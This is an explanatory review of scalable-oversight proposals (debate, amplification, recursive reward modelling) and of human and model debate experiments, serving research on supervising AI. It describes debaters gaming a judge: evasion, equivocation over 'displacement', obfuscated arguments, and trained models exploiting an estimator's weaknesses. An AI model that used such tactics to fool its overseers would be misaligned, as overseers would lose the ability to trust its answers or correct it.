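# Human judgement in AI oversight: what debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling need from people

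## What the oversight proposals ask of people

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Its best-known proposals, all from 2018, are debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. All three keep a person as the final source of the training signal and use AI systems to extend what that person can check, so they depend on human psychology as well as machine learning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued that only experiments on people could answer the psychological questions.

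Such methods are needed because of the way developers train current systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the developers adjust the first model until it earns high predicted scores. This training favours correct outputs only to the extent that people's verdicts do. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives the example of people judging computer code, who may be unable to tell just from reading a program whether it will run. Judges who cannot tell end up rewarding code that looks as if it will run.

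*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided human judgement on 3,957 questions relevant to safety, covering topics such as deceptive model behaviour, unsafe plans and factual claims. The most common answer among three online raters was right 62.5% of the time, while Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 65.3% on the same questions. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models find hard, so the figures do not describe human judgement in general, but they suggest that developers cannot simply assume the human verdict is correct on hard cases.

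### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, begin from the ways in which a person can supervise a task. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a photograph. Others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Beyond these lie answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so that somebody has to point them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, and then somebody has to point that out too. Debate carries this regress to its limit:

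1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person, the judge, reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes both towards whatever wins.

The person acts only at the fourth step. Human time is scarce, so Irving and colleagues expect a reward model trained on human verdicts to judge most of the debates. A finished system can stop after the second step and just answer.

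The running example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, Alice has nothing to add, and Bali wins. If the judge had decided after the opening answers, Bali would have won for a poor reason, and if the judge had decided after Alice's reply, Alaska would have won wrongly. The exchange therefore ends when a debater sees no way to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure.

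The judge in this story had to see that a missing passport outweighs any number of nice beaches, recognise that Bob's reply removes the objection, and be willing to change sides twice. The judge did not need to know anything about passports or think of the objection. Something in the exchange must also be checkable. If Bob had invented the two-week service, either the judge would have to be able to look it up or Alice would have to expose him. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

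A debate is short because it follows only one of many possible lines of argument. Nobody in the example mentioned jet lag or the price of the flight. The judge can ignore them only by assuming that Alice, who wants to win, would have raised them if they were stronger objections than the passport problem. So a verdict is evidence about all the arguments not made, provided that the debaters are skilled and reasonably well matched.

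Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. H stands for the judge, treated as a quick procedure that returns yes or no. Asking the judge a question q directly gives H(q). Rewarding one system for a convincing answer x gives ∃x H(q, x), which means that there is an answer the judge approves. Adding an opponent gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that there is an answer x the judge still approves whatever objection y the opponent finds. More alternating turns widen the range of problems that debate can settle. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a feasible amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

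A judge can, for example, catch a lie about the number of primes below 2<sup>100</sup>, a count too large to check directly. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If she is lying about the total, she is lying about at least one of the halves, and Bob picks one that is wrong. She then splits that half in the same way. After about a hundred splits a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's only other work is some addition.

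The theorem assumes that H never makes a mistake. That is easy to accept in the prime example, because the rules of arithmetic define exactly what a contradiction is. In the holiday example, H is a person deciding whether two weeks is soon enough, and Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy.

### Amplification

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in the same year, and Irving and Askell describe debate as a modified version of it. Here the person takes questions apart:

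1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone.
2. The person splits it into easier questions.
3. AI assistants answer these.
4. The person puts the replies together into an answer to the original question.
5. Developers train a model to produce such answers directly, and copies of that model serve as assistants for harder questions.

People carry out the second and fourth steps. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) links the idea to factored cognition, a research programme at the organisation Ought, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. The hope is that being able to answer small questions well will be enough to answer large ones.

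In the holiday example, the person might ask for January temperatures, flight prices and hotel reviews. All the replies could be correct and the conclusion still wrong, because nobody asked about the passport. Alice has a reason to bring it up in a debate, but in amplification the person has to think of it, or an assistant working on a related question has to mention it unprompted. The person must also remember the original purpose while weighing the replies, which is a different skill from judging someone else's argument. If the person habitually leaves something out, the fifth step adds to the harm, because the model learns to leave it out too and then works as an assistant in the next round.

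### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, most of them at DeepMind, start from ordinary training on human feedback and repeat it at rising levels of difficulty:

1. A person evaluates an agent's behaviour on a task simple enough to evaluate directly, and a reward model learns from the evaluations.
2. The agent learns, by trial and error, to score well with the reward model.
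3. This agent then helps the person to evaluate a more capable agent on a harder task.
4. The person's assisted verdicts train the next reward model, and the cycle starts again.

The proposal assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a bare "yes" gives the evaluator no help in judging whether it is correct. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one. That is plausible, but it relies on a person's ability to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely satisfying.

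In the holiday example, suppose one assistant has learned to check entry rules and another to compare costs, and the person uses both to grade a planning agent's complete itinerary. If the person accepts every report, the assistants are making the judgement, and if the person ignores the reports, they are grading without help again. The proposal therefore needs someone who can tell when the help is good. It needs this at every level, because mistakes in grading the early assistants can distort the advice those assistants give later. Leike and colleagues present the scheme as a research direction and warn readers against treating it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

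### Irving and Askell's argument

Irving and Askell wrote for social scientists and used debate as their example so they could go into depth. They list several reasons why people give unreliable answers to direct questions. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They may lack the relevant knowledge, as a layperson does when asked whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system for a city, take more thinking than a person can do. The correct answer also sometimes depends on the customs of a particular community.

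Since people cannot reliably give the right answers, Irving and Askell suggest that one possible definition of what AI systems should aim at is the answers people would give in reflective equilibrium. This term from philosophy means the state that a person's judgements would reach if the person could correct every bias, draw on all the world's knowledge and think for as long as necessary. Irving and Askell doubt, however, that the concept is well defined for real people.

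Debate rests on the hypothesis that optimal play, meaning making the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. The judge's verdict is the debaters' only incentive to be truthful. If the hypothesis is false, stronger training makes matters worse, because it produces debaters that are better at convincing the judge whether or not their answers are true.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when an opponent points out the bias can reach less biased verdicts than he would alone. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look benefits from a debater who shows him. But a judge who enjoys having his prejudices confirmed rewards the debater who does so, and one with strong confirmation bias (the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes)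 may accept a misleading source and then refuse to hear why it misleads. In the holiday example, such a judge might like the idea of Bali so much that he ignores any point about passports.

They conjecture from this picture that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it. The idea is attractive because it would turn a vague worry into something measurable. But they call it only an intuition, and say it could fail in two ways. There might be a very wide range of ability in which debate only partly works, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also say they don't know which side of the threshold people are on, if a threshold exists.

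The second doubt seems more serious. If the threshold a judge must meet varies with the question, doing well on questions with known answers does not show that a judge can handle the questions debate is meant to answer. Irving and Askell wrote their criteria for informative experiments partly with this problem in mind, and they hoped that selection and training might produce exceptionally able "superjudges".

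They also propose inaction as a fallback when human judgement fails. A driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other at once. They think most decisions about powerful AI systems are different, because a system that detects that a question depends on human disagreement can choose an action that is reasonable either way, or hand the matter back for more deliberation. Delay may have drawbacks, but it resembles not having the system at all.

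This helps when somebody notices the doubt, but it does little when a judge is confidently wrong, because such a judge sees no reason to wait. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to do safety research, describes a dangerous version of this problem, in which an overly optimistic safety assessment leads developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake.

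### Random and systematic error

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on their pattern as well as their number. Suppose a judge decides 100 holiday debates and gets about 80 right. If the mistakes are random error, such as lapses of attention, the judge has a one-in-five chance of slipping in every debate, independently of the subject and of what other judges do. Five such judges voting by majority would get about 94 right, and with twenty-one judges the majority would be wrong about once in a thousand debates.

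In the other version, the judge is wrong only about the 20 debates that depend on entry rules, because he and the other judges all believe that anyone with a ticket can board. This is systematic error, so a thousand judges get the same 80 debates right as five do.

The two patterns affect training very differently. When judges make random errors, a true answer still wins four times out of five on every kind of question, so honesty remains the better strategy. When judges share the false belief, a false claim about entry rules wins every time. A debater that learns this can also steer other debates towards entry rules, so the number of lost debates could rise above 20. Irving and colleagues similarly note that a model trained directly on human answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors.

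UK AISI traces systematic error to idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. More AI assistance does not automatically cancel this error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objects that debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way of combining correlated evidence. If ten reports share a flaw, a judge who counts them as ten independent confirmations will be far too confident.

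### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

In debate, people are involved before and after the verdict as well as in judging. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that human judgements shape every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems and supervising their work. They name five bottlenecks.

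The first is biased and context-sensitive judgement. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples from decades of psychology: an irrelevant third option can change which of two others a person prefers, an initial number pulls later estimates towards it, and people stop searching once they have found something acceptable. Each of these could skew many raters' judgements in the same direction.

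Two careful judges with the same facts may still disagree because they hold different values. The early proposals mostly set this problem aside. Irving and Askell write about aligning a system to one individual, which they consider already hard, and Leike and colleagues leave open whose preferences a system should follow.

Limited attention and throughput restrict how much people can judge. Irving and Askell could not rule out a need for tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. UK AISI adds that it is hard for auditors looking for rare sabotage to stay alert when nearly all the work they check is fine.

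Debate requires counterfactual reasoning from the judge, and people's ability to do this is limited. To trust the verdict for Bali, the judge has to consider what Alice would have said if there had been a better objection. Someone grading an agent's actions likewise has to imagine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

All three protocols were invented to relieve the last bottleneck, expertise-limited verification. They give the person smaller or better-prepared things to judge, such as a single disputed claim, a sub-question or an assistant's report. The person still has to judge these correctly, with the biases and limited attention described under the other bottlenecks.

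## Experiments with people in place of machines

Debate needs two machines that can argue in ordinary language, and in 2019 no machine could do this well enough. Researchers could try the method on toy problems, but Irving and Askell suspected that the weaknesses of human judges might show up only in realistic discussions, such as those about values. They therefore proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the debaters as well. An all-human debate involves no machine learning, so a psychologist can run it without waiting for better models. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in interface design, in which a hidden person does the work of a program that nobody has written yet. In these debates, however, everyone would know who was human.

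In a 2018 talk, Askell gave another reason for starting early. Once training begins, it may be hard to tell whether the judges' verdicts are any good. She wanted researchers to find capable judges beforehand by testing people on questions whose answers the researchers could verify.

Models can now argue fluently, and researchers have tested them with human judges, but all-human debates are still a good way to find flaws in the rules. If a person playing the liar finds a trick that fools careful judges, a model trained on millions of debates will probably find it too. A win for the honest debater is weaker evidence that the rules work, since the loser may simply have been a poor liar. Irving and Askell also thought failures would be easier to believe than successes, and hoped that a comparison between two debate formats would apply to advanced AI better than any single accuracy figure. UK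 AISI still recommends using people in place of models to test protocols that language models cannot yet carry out.

### Choosing a question

Irving and Askell list nine properties that a test question should have:

1. The experimenters know the true answer independently of the debate.
2. A false answer is plausible. Otherwise honesty wins because the truth is obvious, however bad the judge.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise the experimenters could just ask the judge.
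4. A conclusive argument is too long for the debate. Otherwise one side can write out a proof and ignore the opponent.
5. The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if only the debaters saw it.
6. The liar has no "tells", such as a change in tone of voice or a pause to think. An AI system would not have the same ones.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results.
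8. Optionally, the question brings out a known bias.
9. Ideally, it resembles the questions people will want AI to answer, in science, mathematics or ethics.

It is hard to meet all these requirements at once. The experimenters must know the answer and the judge must not, which rules out both very hard and very easy questions. Experts know more than lay judges, but recruiting many of them is expensive. Experts may also be bad liars, since most fields, except possibly law, politics and philosophy, train people only to tell the truth. People tend to disagree about questions that bring out an ethical bias, so the experimenters may have no agreed answer to check against. Synthetic tasks avoid many of these conflicts but are unrealistic. Irving and Askell suggest starting with them and working up to more realistic ones.

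A question can be useful in these experiments even when only part of the right answer is known. In an earlier field experiment, economists answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, varying only whether the name sounded white or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to such a decision, to see whether a judge who hears the bias pointed out will set it aside. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserves the job, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name. One difficulty is that debate judges, unlike the original employers, would know they were in an experiment. Gambles are another standard tool for studying bias, but a short calculation often proves which gamble is better, so the liar has no chance of winning and the question fails the fourth criterion.

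### Training the debaters first

For Irving and Askell, an experiment should test whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a particular task and judge, not whether honest debaters usually win. Suppose experimenters recruit debaters at random and the honest side wins 80 debates out of 100. The judges may be good, or the liars may be beginners. If the liars then practise, keep the tactics that work and win half of the next 100 debates, the first result mostly reflected their inexperience and was weak evidence about the judges.

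An experiment therefore has two stages. The experimenters first let the debaters practise against each other and keep those who win often, then measure the judges. This is expensive, because a new task may need new debaters. The results are also never fully conclusive, since there may be a better dishonest strategy that nobody has thought of. Irving and Askell worry most that the error may go in one direction, because debate will look safer than it is if people are reluctant to lie or out of practice.

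### Cats, dogs and quantum computers

In the first informal trial, two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can see the photograph, but the judge can't. One argues for the true answer and the other for the false one. They may draw rectangles on the judge's blank screen and describe what is inside, and they are free to lie. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate guaranteed to be true.

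In one game the animal is a dog. Red, who is honest, marks a long floppy ear. Blue marks a smaller part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. Red answers that if Blue were right, part of the head would be next to the ear, and marks that spot, which shows brick. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red marks the area where the edge of the bricks would then have to be. That area is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

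Each lie commits Blue to a claim about a smaller area of the picture, until a single pixel could expose it. In informal play the honest side won most of the time, but Irving and Askell warn that this may be an artefact of using human players. For example, a judge could give each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can read them off, but the liar has to invent them quickly, which is hard for a person and might be easy for a machine. The task does well on plausibility, checkable facts and supply of questions, and badly on tells, biases and realism.

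In the next trials, experts debated in front of lay judges. One question was whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which means, roughly, that fast algorithms without coin flips can solve everything that fast algorithms with them can. The debaters could point to a snippet of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. To reduce tells, they wrote the transcript with very little input from the one layperson present and then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room picked the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater didn't know that, so nobody corrected the mistake, though it would have been easy to do. Limiting the judge's input had removed some of the tells, but it had also left the honest debater with no way to find out what the judge was thinking.

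In the second expert debate, the judge could interrupt with questions. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of N true-or-false inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Red, who was lying, said it would take about N² steps. Blue defended what both debaters believed, that the number of steps probably grows exponentially with N. Nobody has proved this, so the "true answer" was partly expert opinion.

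After many detours, the debate narrowed to one step in Red's supposed algorithm. Red said this step takes a little "amplitude" from one state of the computer and adds the same amount to another. A state's amplitude is a number whose square gives the probability of that state. Blue used the one Wikipedia sentence allowed to each side to establish that the probabilities must always add up to one, which is enough to expose the lie. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 have squares that add up to 1, but moving 0.1 from the second to the first makes both 0.7, and their squares add up to 0.98. A judge who knows no quantum mechanics can check this. Red replied that a measurement afterwards restores the total, and Blue answered that the laws of physics also apply before the measurement. The debate then reached its word limit.

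All the judges picked Blue, including several who saw only the finished transcript. Irving and Askell say that the transcripts of this debate are not real data, and they describe the P and BPP debate only as an informal attempt. Askell told her audience that people seemed to shift their views in the right direction, but that there was too little data "to say for sure". The trials were more useful for showing how much the rules matter, since a change as small as letting the judge ask questions fixed an obvious fault.

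### OpenAI's debates of 2019 and 2020

A team at OpenAI then focused on the rules. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the problem to a layperson hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look. The team wanted rules under which the physicist earns the most by being right, because the same rules might work for training an AI system.

The team began in the third quarter of 2019 with free-text debates, in which debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The plan was to show the transcripts to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk and compare their accuracy with two baselines, one in which the judge saw no arguments and one in which the judge read a single explanation, which might support the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each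 debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

This made them change what they were measuring. A small but significant improvement over a baseline would not show that honesty has a built-in advantage, so they set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read and decide. They also stopped collecting large samples. Instead, team members and contractors ran debates, looked for the reason a debate had failed, changed the rules and tried again. The results therefore describe how people cheat but do not measure how often an average judge would be fooled.

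Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. A typical question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. Debaters could understand this problem thoroughly while careful judges still got it wrong. The team rejected a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed what happens but neither debaters nor experimenters could explain it. Other questions turned out to have a second defensible answer. The team later added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and settled what the wording meant without seeing the debate.

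In free-text debates the liar often won by being evasive. When asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied, one dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant and replied with a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections were still unanswered. Other liars controlled how both sides approached the problem. They divided it up in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true, which left the honest debater criticising the liar's argument instead of presenting one.

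The team replaced free text with rounds, in which both debaters support their side with two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the judge has only a narrow point to decide. Whoever wins that point wins the debate. The team also told judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads. A judge can then accept anything the two sides agree on and can decide the debate on a single proven lie, which is easier than weighing two whole cases.

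### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Narrow points also made it easier to cheat by using a phrase with two meanings. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" can mean the space that the ice alone takes up below the waterline. This increases, but it doesn't raise the water, because the ice only fills space that the air filled before. The phrase can also mean the space that the ice and air take up together below the waterline. The water would spill over if that increased, but it stays the same.

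The liar can switch between two meanings, referring to the ice alone when the opponent denies that the displacement increases, and to ice and air together when the opponent accepts the increase but denies that water spills over. The honest debater can explain the trick, but has only 250 characters to do so, and the judge has to keep two rounds in mind at once to follow the explanation. Judges cannot simply punish vague wording, because honest debaters also write vaguely when space is short.

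Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of anything that happened after it was saved. In this example, the opponent would ask whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy has no information about which half of the argument is under attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it answers "ice only", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the increase. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes both to the judge. The questioning happens outside the debate and takes none of the judge's time.

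Cross-examination also expands the range of problems that debate can settle in theory. Irving and colleagues had shown that ideal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. When a computation is too big to describe in the transcript, the debaters can only describe its stages vaguely, which makes the iceberg trick possible. Cross-examination makes the liar commit to every detail without writing it all down, so ideal debate can then settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

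Experimenters can't save a copy of a human debater, so all-human debates use substitutes. In one, called backtracking, the debaters tell each other in advance what they mean. If an answer still surprises one of them, they return to the round where the term first appeared, settle its meaning and continue from there. A losing debater could keep going back indefinitely, so the method works only if both debaters play fair, but dishonest debaters are supposed to look for every advantage.

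The other imitation uses teams of two. One member leaves the room and later answers the question from the transcript and notes up to the point in dispute. In the first version, which the researchers had not tested when they published it, the challenger's own partner then had to guess which of two answers came from the absent teammate, and a correct guess won the debate. A reader commented on the write-up that blind guessing succeeds half the time, so any team with a less than even chance of persuading the judge should challenge at once. Teammates are also different people who can honestly understand the same phrase differently, and the rule would count this against them.

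There is little evidence that cross-examination helps people. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed promising in several practical examples. UK AISI says that more recent human debate experiments have not used cross-examination, and that it would like to see studies replicate the benefit.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The team ran into a worse problem next, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she argued that one pipe squirts farther, using the Bernoulli principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly certain that this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

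Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, gave the problem its name in December 2020. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step. For example, a quick test can prove that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it, Bob knows that one of her two statements is false. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do this for a large enough number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to fool anyone, because Bob might persuade the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They also gave a general recipe for constructing such arguments.

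Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F.

1. She picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle. Both think it as likely to be true as false.
2. She argues that A is true and that A implies F. If both were correct, F would follow.
3. Because F is false, exactly one of the two is wrong. If A is false, it is the first. If A is true, it is the second, since a true statement cannot imply a false one.
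4. Bob has to choose which to attack. He doesn't know whether A is true, so he can only guess.
5. Alice defends whichever he attacks in the same way, using a new statement: B to defend "A", or C to defend "A implies F".

After two rounds of splitting, her whole argument consists of four claims:

| Alice's claim | When it is the false one |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| If B implies A, then A is true | A is false and B is false |
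| C implies that A implies F | A is true and C is true |
| If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one claim in the table is false, and each claim is equally likely to be false. To find it, Bob would need to know whether A is true, and then whether B or C is, but Alice chose all of these claims because he can't know. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one mistake. If Bob guesses at every split, he has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the mistake. Otherwise, the debate ends on a true claim, the judge correctly says it is true, and Alice wins.

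A better judge would not help here, because this judge made no error, had no bias and understood every claim. The judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and another who doesn't, and any step the judge checks is almost certainly fine. Bob can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that nothing obvious distinguished these arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. The judges in these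 debates came from an online recruitment service and had passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning, which the team introduced after unscreened workers gave poor verdicts.

The honest side has difficulty because an expert may have good reasons for believing an answer that are not steps a layperson can check. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because a way of approaching such problems has worked many times before. When the physicist has to write out a chain of checkable steps, it does not follow the route by which the physicist reached the answer, and the physicist's instincts are little help in finding a mistake in it.

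Irving and colleagues had proved their theorem for debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find any mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with real debaters, one can essentially trust only arguments that are small enough for the debaters to check with their computing power, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They expected many important decisions to depend on arguments that are neither. They thought the problem might also limit amplification, because a person can divide a question into parts that the assistants cannot answer. They suggested that machine learning experiments or theory would be a better way to make progress than more debates between people.

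### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a theoretical reply. The current version of the full paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which three additional authors found and fixed. The protocol relieves Bob of having to find the mistake:

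1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks it is that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice divides her case into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of them.
4. Alice picks one claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

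Alice earns points when Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. Bob loses whatever points she gains. In the last round, his probability is compared with the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is checked for consistency with the probabilities he gives for the parts of the claim.

This changes what happens to the four claims in the table. Bob knows that one of them is false but not which one, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. Suppose the next step is a human verdict, and Alice picks a claim and says that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" would do no better. To come out ahead on average, she would have to know where her own argument fails, and she built it so that neither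 she nor Bob could know. Bob may also say that exactly one of the four claims is false, which leaves F with no support.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who limits her gains in this way with not much more computing power than she has. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims Alice makes per round, so she is allowed only a few at a time.

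This protection can also hurt honest provers. Bob may slightly doubt each step of a true argument, and if the argument needs every step to hold, the small doubts add up. The theorem therefore assumes that the honest Alice can find a *stable* way to divide her case into smaller claims. Suppose each smaller claim differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The division is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is then at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number.

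A literature review can be stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. A 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 100. If every way of dividing up a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, and they argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends so precisely on many imprecise judgements anyway.

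The guaranteed reward may be small, however. The theorem guarantees the honest Alice an average reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of times the debate divides a claim. With ρ at 4 and d at 5, this is 1 in 4,096, while a single verdict can move the score by nearly a whole point. The theorem also assumes that the human verdict on the last claim is correct. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that repeatedly divide questions. The physics debates partly support her caution, since the honest arguments in them were also long and depended on many steps.

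Nobody appears to have tested the protocol with people. UK AISI described it as untested and invited researchers to try it with human participants. It also invited them to measure how much small changes in the inputs alter a debate's outcome, which would show whether stability is a realistic assumption. A human trial would be difficult to set up. The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeatedly querying Alice's strategy, and a human Bob would have to learn to give reliable probabilities from far fewer debates. The experimenters would also have to train Alice to look for his errors, because otherwise a good result would mean little.

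Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate with machines only. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. Training did not produce truthful reasoning. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can learn, not just the size of the models. This is hard to confirm with models this small, and the experiment does not show how a human judge or estimator would do.

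## Judging when the debaters know more than the judge

In OpenAI's physics debates, an honest debater could be sure that an argument was wrong and still not find the mistake. Most later debate experiments have studied an easier situation, in which both debaters can look up the answer but the judge can't. If hearing both sides doesn't help the judge even then, debate is unlikely to help on harder questions.

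### A story the judge cannot read

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, including science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its makers gave some readers 45 seconds to search the text and others unlimited time. Researchers can therefore pick questions that hurried readers tend to get wrong and careful readers get right. They assign the correct answer to one debater and the most tempting wrong answer to another, and both debaters have the whole story. In the strictest version, the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quote from the story. Software marks the quotations that match the text.

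In an example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), an alien ship is carrying off a group of people, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that this is typical of bounty hunters. The opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's explanation that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

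Both quotations are real, but a verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story, and the judge still has to decide what they show. A judge who cannot read the story also cannot check that it never mentions bounty hunters, because no quotation can prove that. But if it did mention them, the debater whose case needed them would have quoted the line, an assurance the judge does not get from a single adviser.

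The design meets most of Irving and Askell's criteria for a test question. The stories are fiction, so judges also can't know the answer from other sources.

### What counts as an improvement

An accuracy of 80% may be a success or a failure, depending on the baseline. Suppose that a judge has two answers to choose from and believes whatever an adviser says. This judge's accuracy would be:

| Format | Who advises the judge | Accuracy of a judge who always defers |
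|---|---|---|
| No help | Nobody, so the judge guesses | 50% |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time | 50% |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who defends the answer it chose itself | The adviser's own accuracy, for example 90% |
| Debate | Two advisers who disagree, so the judge cannot defer to both | 50% |

If judges do better with a debate than with no help, they have learned something from it, but they might have learned just as much from the quotations alone. If they do better with a debate than in consultancy, where they hear from only one adviser, the opponent protects them from an adviser who is often lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but acknowledges that a real model may be right more than half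 the time.

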